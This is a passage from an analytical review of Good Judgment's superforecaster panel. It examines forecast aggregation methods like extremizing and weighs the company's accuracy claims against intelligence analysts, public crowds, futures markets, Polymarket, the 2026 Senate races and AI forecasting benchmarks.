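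There are good reasons to be cautious about extremizing, though. The model assumes that each forecaster is well calibrated, but the tournament's volunteers were somewhat overconfident. Noise also makes individual forecasts too extreme, which counteracts the average's tendency to be too moderate. And a value of a that suits past questions may not suit future ones. The project estimated its adjustment from earlier data, but an expert whom Kokotajlo interviewed believed that extremizing's success in the tournament was a fluke, and that it should be expected to bring small gains most of the time and occasional large losses.

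The usual formula can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that forecasts should move away from the base rate instead of from 50%. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and two people with separate evidence each raise their estimate to 30%. Together their evidence justifies about 62%, but the formula with a = 2 lowers the forecast to 16%. The coin example avoids this problem only because its starting probability is 50%. In tests on several public data sets, the paper's method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases.

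### Why it helps this panel less

The panel's members share their evidence before the company combines their forecasts. If the two people in the coin example tell each other what they saw, both will say 4/5, and their average will also be 4/5. Extremizing it with a = 2 would count the same evidence again and give 94%. Real teams share only part of what they know, so extremizing with a smaller a might still help.

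Averaging also improves forecasts less when they are already good. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up to the noise study, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, and superforecasters have relatively little of it. Kokotajlo likewise reports that the project's algorithm helped ordinary forecasters most and superforecasters only a little. In the second year, one superforecaster beat the algorithm single-handedly. The company's later figures fit this pattern. Christopher Karvetski's 2021 white paper for the company implies that its unspecified aggregation methods cut error by about 12% for the superforecaster panel and 25% for the public crowd.

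The company says that sophisticated methods added little. In the tournament's second year, it reports, the simple median of the five elite teams' forecasts was "virtually indistinguishable" from the project's best algorithm, which also drew on 1,200 other forecasters. This account comes from Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*, a copy of a company page saved in March 2026.

The two results were bound to be similar, because the algorithm included the superforecasters' own forecasts and favoured people with good records. Still, the similarity suggests that once a group contains very good forecasters who talk to each other, the choice of formula matters much less than the choice of people.

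### The current algorithm

The company has not published its current algorithm, and the available evidence doesn't settle how it works. Hatch spoke of "the median" in 2020 when he explained why eccentric forecasts do no harm, but he may have been simplifying. He also described an exercise on long-term investment returns in which participants give estimates, share and vote on comments, make a final update and take the median, but that isn't the panel's ordinary work. Built In's *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions* lists extremizing among the findings on which the company was built, which suggests that the company may have used it at some point.

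Outsiders therefore don't know how quickly the algorithm discounts old forecasts, whether it gives some members more weight than others, or how far, if at all, it extremizes. These choices affect how a client should read the dashboard. If the company reports the median, 70% means the typical member's forecast is roughly 70%. If it averages and then extremizes with a = 2, the same 70% could come from members whose forecasts average only 60%.

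## Does the record support what the company says?

Good Judgment tells clients on its website that superforecasters "have beaten all head-to-head competitors". Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, a copy of that page saved in March 2026, includes among these competitors rival research teams in the IARPA tournament, US intelligence analysts, and hybrid systems that paired machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. In other publications, the company also lists the public crowd on Good Judgment Open, the futures markets and the prediction market Polymarket.

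The company uses "30% more accurate" to mean a Brier score that is 30% lower. Percentages like this can make small differences look large when both sides forecast well. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 99% chance has a Brier score 96% lower than someone who gave it 95%, though few clients would act differently on the two forecasts.

### Rival research teams

The company says that the simple median of the superforecasters' forecasts was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team in the tournament. The figures come from the second year, when the superforecasters first worked together.

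This is the best supported of the company's claims. The project chose its superforecasters on first-year results, so luck in that year can't explain the lead. The range also fits the 40% lead that Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues reported for the project as a whole. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of another company page, the project beat the control group by more than 50%, and Rieber, the government's manager, called this the largest improvement in judgmental forecasting accuracy in the literature.

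The result is old, though. The rivals were academic and industry teams testing methods in 2012 and 2013, and their scores are little help in judging how the panel compares with the markets and AI systems a client could consult today.

### Intelligence analysts

The company's most famous claim is that its forecasters beat intelligence analysts who could read classified information. Karvetski wrote in a 2021 white paper that the "elite Superforecasters" were over 30% more accurate than analysts forecasting the same events, but no published data support that wording.

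The figure usually goes back to an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. They compared two combined forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. One came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts traded. The other came from All Surveys Logit, the project's most accurate method for combining forecasts, which weighted and extremized the forecasts of people who stated probabilities directly instead of trading. Most of these people were ordinary volunteers, but some were superforecasters. The analysts' market scored 0.23 and the project's method 0.15, an improvement of 34.7%.

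The company has conceded much of this. Two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, wrote that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. On its track-record page, the company now credits the 30% figure to "Good Judgment", which is defensible, but the line still appears under the heading about superforecasters.

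The origin of the 30% figure is unclear. The columnist David Ignatius reported in *The Washington Post* on 1 November 2013 that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to secret intercepts. By then fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest that Ignatius may have seen second-year results, but they don't know.

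The cause of the gap is also disputed. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, argues that part of it came from the aggregation method. The project also ran a prediction market for its own volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. If the gap came only from the amateurs knowing more, their market should have beaten the analysts' market too. The analysts' market also seems to have had little trading, which makes prices less reliable. Putting the analysts' forecasts through the project's algorithm might have closed much of the gap.

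Tim Oliver, commenting on the review, replied that nobody had separated the effect of the algorithm from the other explanations Goldstein and colleagues offered. These included that the project paid its forecasters and that analysts may give information too much weight because it is secret. Yagudin answered that "likely partly" was about as strong a claim as the evidence allowed.

That reading seems right. The comparison between the two markets is suggestive, but the project's surveys included superforecasters working in elite teams, and there was no superforecaster market that year. The project ran one the next year, and the company's chief data scientist found no significant difference between it and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. This doesn't settle the argument, because the superforecasters' skill may have made up for a disadvantage of markets.

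Another objection in the review is that Goldstein and colleagues picked the winning method after seeing the results. They replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so this objection matters less.

The study is also weak evidence on whether superforecasters beat experts in their own fields. Analysts tend to specialise, and another commenter pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Few studies test this directly. In the best one that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Hatch replied that clients should combine superforecasters and experts.

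### Public crowds

The track-record page also reports that superforecasters beat a client's experts and a crowd in a ClearerThinking.org contest on a new administration's policies. One of the review's authors objected that people had wrongly advertised the contest as superforecasters against experts, and said the crowd was made up of Mechanical Turk workers.

Karvetski provides much better evidence. He used 108 questions that the company had posted over six years on both the panel's private platform and Good Judgment Open. The questions covered elections, economics, Covid-19 and other world events, and stayed open for 214 days on average. In all, 219 superforecasters and 14,179 public users forecast on at least one question.

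To keep timing from favouring either group, Karvetski compared only forecasts that both groups made on the same question on the same day. This left 16,358 matched days, counted separately for each question. For each one he averaged the scores within each group, then averaged over all the days. He also combined each group's forecasts with the company's own methods and scored the results. The errors below are on the original Brier scale, from 0 to 2.

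| Measure | Superforecasters | Public users |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of individual forecasts | 0.166 | 0.259 |
| Average error of combined forecasts | 0.146 | 0.195 |
| Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | 1.4 points | 6.8 points |
| Average probability given to outcomes that happened | 74% | 68% |
| Average probability given to outcomes that did not | 12% | 16% |
| Typical scatter on the same question and day | 4.6 points | 10.2 points |

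The superforecasters' individual error was 36% lower than the public users', and their combined error was 25% lower. They were better calibrated, better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't, and less noisy. The public users did badly with probabilities near zero, as outcomes they gave an average probability of 0.4% happened 6.5% of the time. The superforecasters were about as accurate 30 days before a question resolved as the public users were just before it resolved.

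These differences are large and consistent across every measure. But Karvetski wrote the paper for the company, which had also chosen the questions, and most of the public users in the comparison were casual forecasters. The average public user forecast on fewer than three of the 108 questions and made 2.8 forecasts on each, while the average superforecaster forecast on 25 and made almost 11 on each. Comparing forecasts from the same day removes the advantage of forecasting later, but not the advantage of having followed a question for months. Karvetski did not report a comparison with the site's regular users, which would be a harder test.

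For a client, the 25% matters more than the 36%, because the client buys the combined forecast and can see the public one for free. But an average matched day had only about three forecasts from superforecasters and between five and six from public users. Karvetski doesn't explain whether older forecasts counted too. If they didn't, the public crowd was tiny, and a crowd of hundreds would have cancelled more of its noise. The 16,358 days also cover only 108 questions, and a forecast that is wrong one day is usually wrong the next, so the days aren't independent evidence.

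Karvetski also argues that the superforecasters' lead grew as questions became harder to forecast. On days when the public users were completely wrong and scored 2.0, the superforecasters averaged 1.22. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because almost any other group will look better on days picked for being one group's worst.

### Interest rates

Markets are harder to beat, because traders lose money when they are wrong. The company's favourite example is the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Longterm Wiki's *Good Judgment’s 2024 in Review* reports the company's claim that superforecasters beat the futures markets by 22% in 2024. Joel Suss, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, found in his own analysis that they were 30% more accurate on average over 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes his conclusion that the lead "is looking less fluky as time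 goes on".

Suss doesn't work for the company, so this is better evidence than its own calculations. Still, the Fed normally decides on rates only eight times a year, and successive decisions tend to go the same way. The percentages can also come from fairly small differences in confidence. Before the September 2025 cut, the panel's probability was 100% and the market's was in the low 90s, which gives scores of 0 and about 0.006 on the short Brier scale. Futures prices also aren't pure forecasts, because some traders use futures as insurance and will accept a price that differs from what they expect.

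Good Judgment went further in December 2025, when its *Superforecasting the Fed* said that the panel would be about twice as accurate as both the futures and Polymarket if the Fed cut rates that month. The same post says that Polymarket simply tracked the futures, so beating both would hardly count as two separate successes. Polymarket lacked forecasts for some meetings, such as the one that ended on 1 May 2024, so Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares the panel with Polymarket only on days when both had data.

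Fed funds futures may not be the hardest benchmark to beat. Fortune (2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper which found that Kalshi, a US prediction market, had an edge over them. The outcome Kalshi's traders thought most likely was right for every Fed decision from 2022 to June 2025. Picking the right outcome is easier than giving it the right probability, so this doesn't show that Kalshi would beat the panel. But Kalshi's edge does mean that beating futures is a weaker claim than beating "the market".

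### The 2026 Senate races

The company's most recent comparison covers 16 US Senate races. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026), posted the day after the election, gives the panel an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, using forecasts from the day before the vote. The scores assumed that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win Alaska, where votes were still being counted. The Associated Press called the race for her on 17 November (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), so the scores didn't need correcting.

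The panel's forecasts show that these scores, unlike the white paper's, are on the short scale. On the original scale, its scores for just five of the 16 races would add up to 1.94, but an average of 0.086 across all 16 means a total of only 1.38.

Those five races also account for the panel's lead:

| Race | Panel: chance of a Democratic win | Polymarket | Panel's score | Polymarket's score | Panel's advantage |
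|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.230 | 0.325 | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.490 | 0.548 | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.203 | 0.221 | 0.018 |

The advantages in the five races add up to about 0.25. An average gap of 0.015 over all 16 races comes to 0.24, so the gaps in the other eleven roughly cancelled out. Polymarket was closer in Maine, Nebraska and Alaska.

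In each of the five races, the panel gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. This looks more like one correct judgment about the national mood than five separate successes. Senate races tend to swing together, so if polls underestimate a party in Ohio, they probably underestimate it in Michigan and Iowa too. If the mood had been a little different, the panel could have done worse than Polymarket in several of these races at once. If Iowa alone had gone the other way, the panel's lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. If Ohio had too, Polymarket would have led by about 0.01.

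The panel deserves some credit for timing. A week before the election, it gave the Democrat in Kansas a 52% chance of winning, while Polymarket gave him 38%. By the eve of the vote, the market had moved to 53%. Scoring only the final day's forecasts leaves out most of that early advantage. The company sent these forecasts to newsletter subscribers before the vote, so it couldn't adjust them afterwards, although it could choose which comparisons to publicise.

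### AI forecasters

The company says that 100 superforecasters beat hybrid systems. The summary on its track-record page doesn't give the margin, and machine forecasting has improved so much since then that the result hardly matters now.

Newer comparisons are much closer. ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters, and in July 2026 its operators announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, which suit a machine that can look up a lot of data quickly. Others come from forecasting sites and prediction markets and often need judgment about one-off events. On the second kind,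 Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI had done before.

The human forecasters were superforecasters, but the Institute had last collected their forecasts in 2024. It used statistical extrapolation to compare the superforecasters with systems that answered different questions two years later, and it acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, emphasizes this and adds that the superforecasters, unlike the panel, worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The objection is fair but perhaps less important than the company suggests, because the Institute used the superforecasters' median, and teamwork probably improves a combined forecast less than it improves individual ones.

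Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its input. The company prefers to cite a *Financial Times* test on Fed decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based sources. Superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. But the test covered only one AI system and one narrow subject, and a developer could build a forecaster that doesn't use market prices.

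The other main comparison is run by Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and doesn't involve the company's panel. It pits ten of Metaculus's own professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but isn't now.

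Good Judgment says its panel is still useful because it answers questions from real decision makers, many about novel situations with little data, and because people check the work. The company uses AI to help write questions and reports, but keeps humans involved in everything it does for clients. It says that AI models haven't equalled the panel in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. Clients also get written reasons with the probabilities.

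The advantage of superforecasters' written reasons may be shrinking. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, agrees that decision makers need to know why something is likely, but expects AI to meet that need because it can answer detailed questions quickly and cheaply. None of the comparisons above measured whose reasons were better.

AI may be less of a challenge to the panel on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them, but the Institute had not finished the experiment that would test this.
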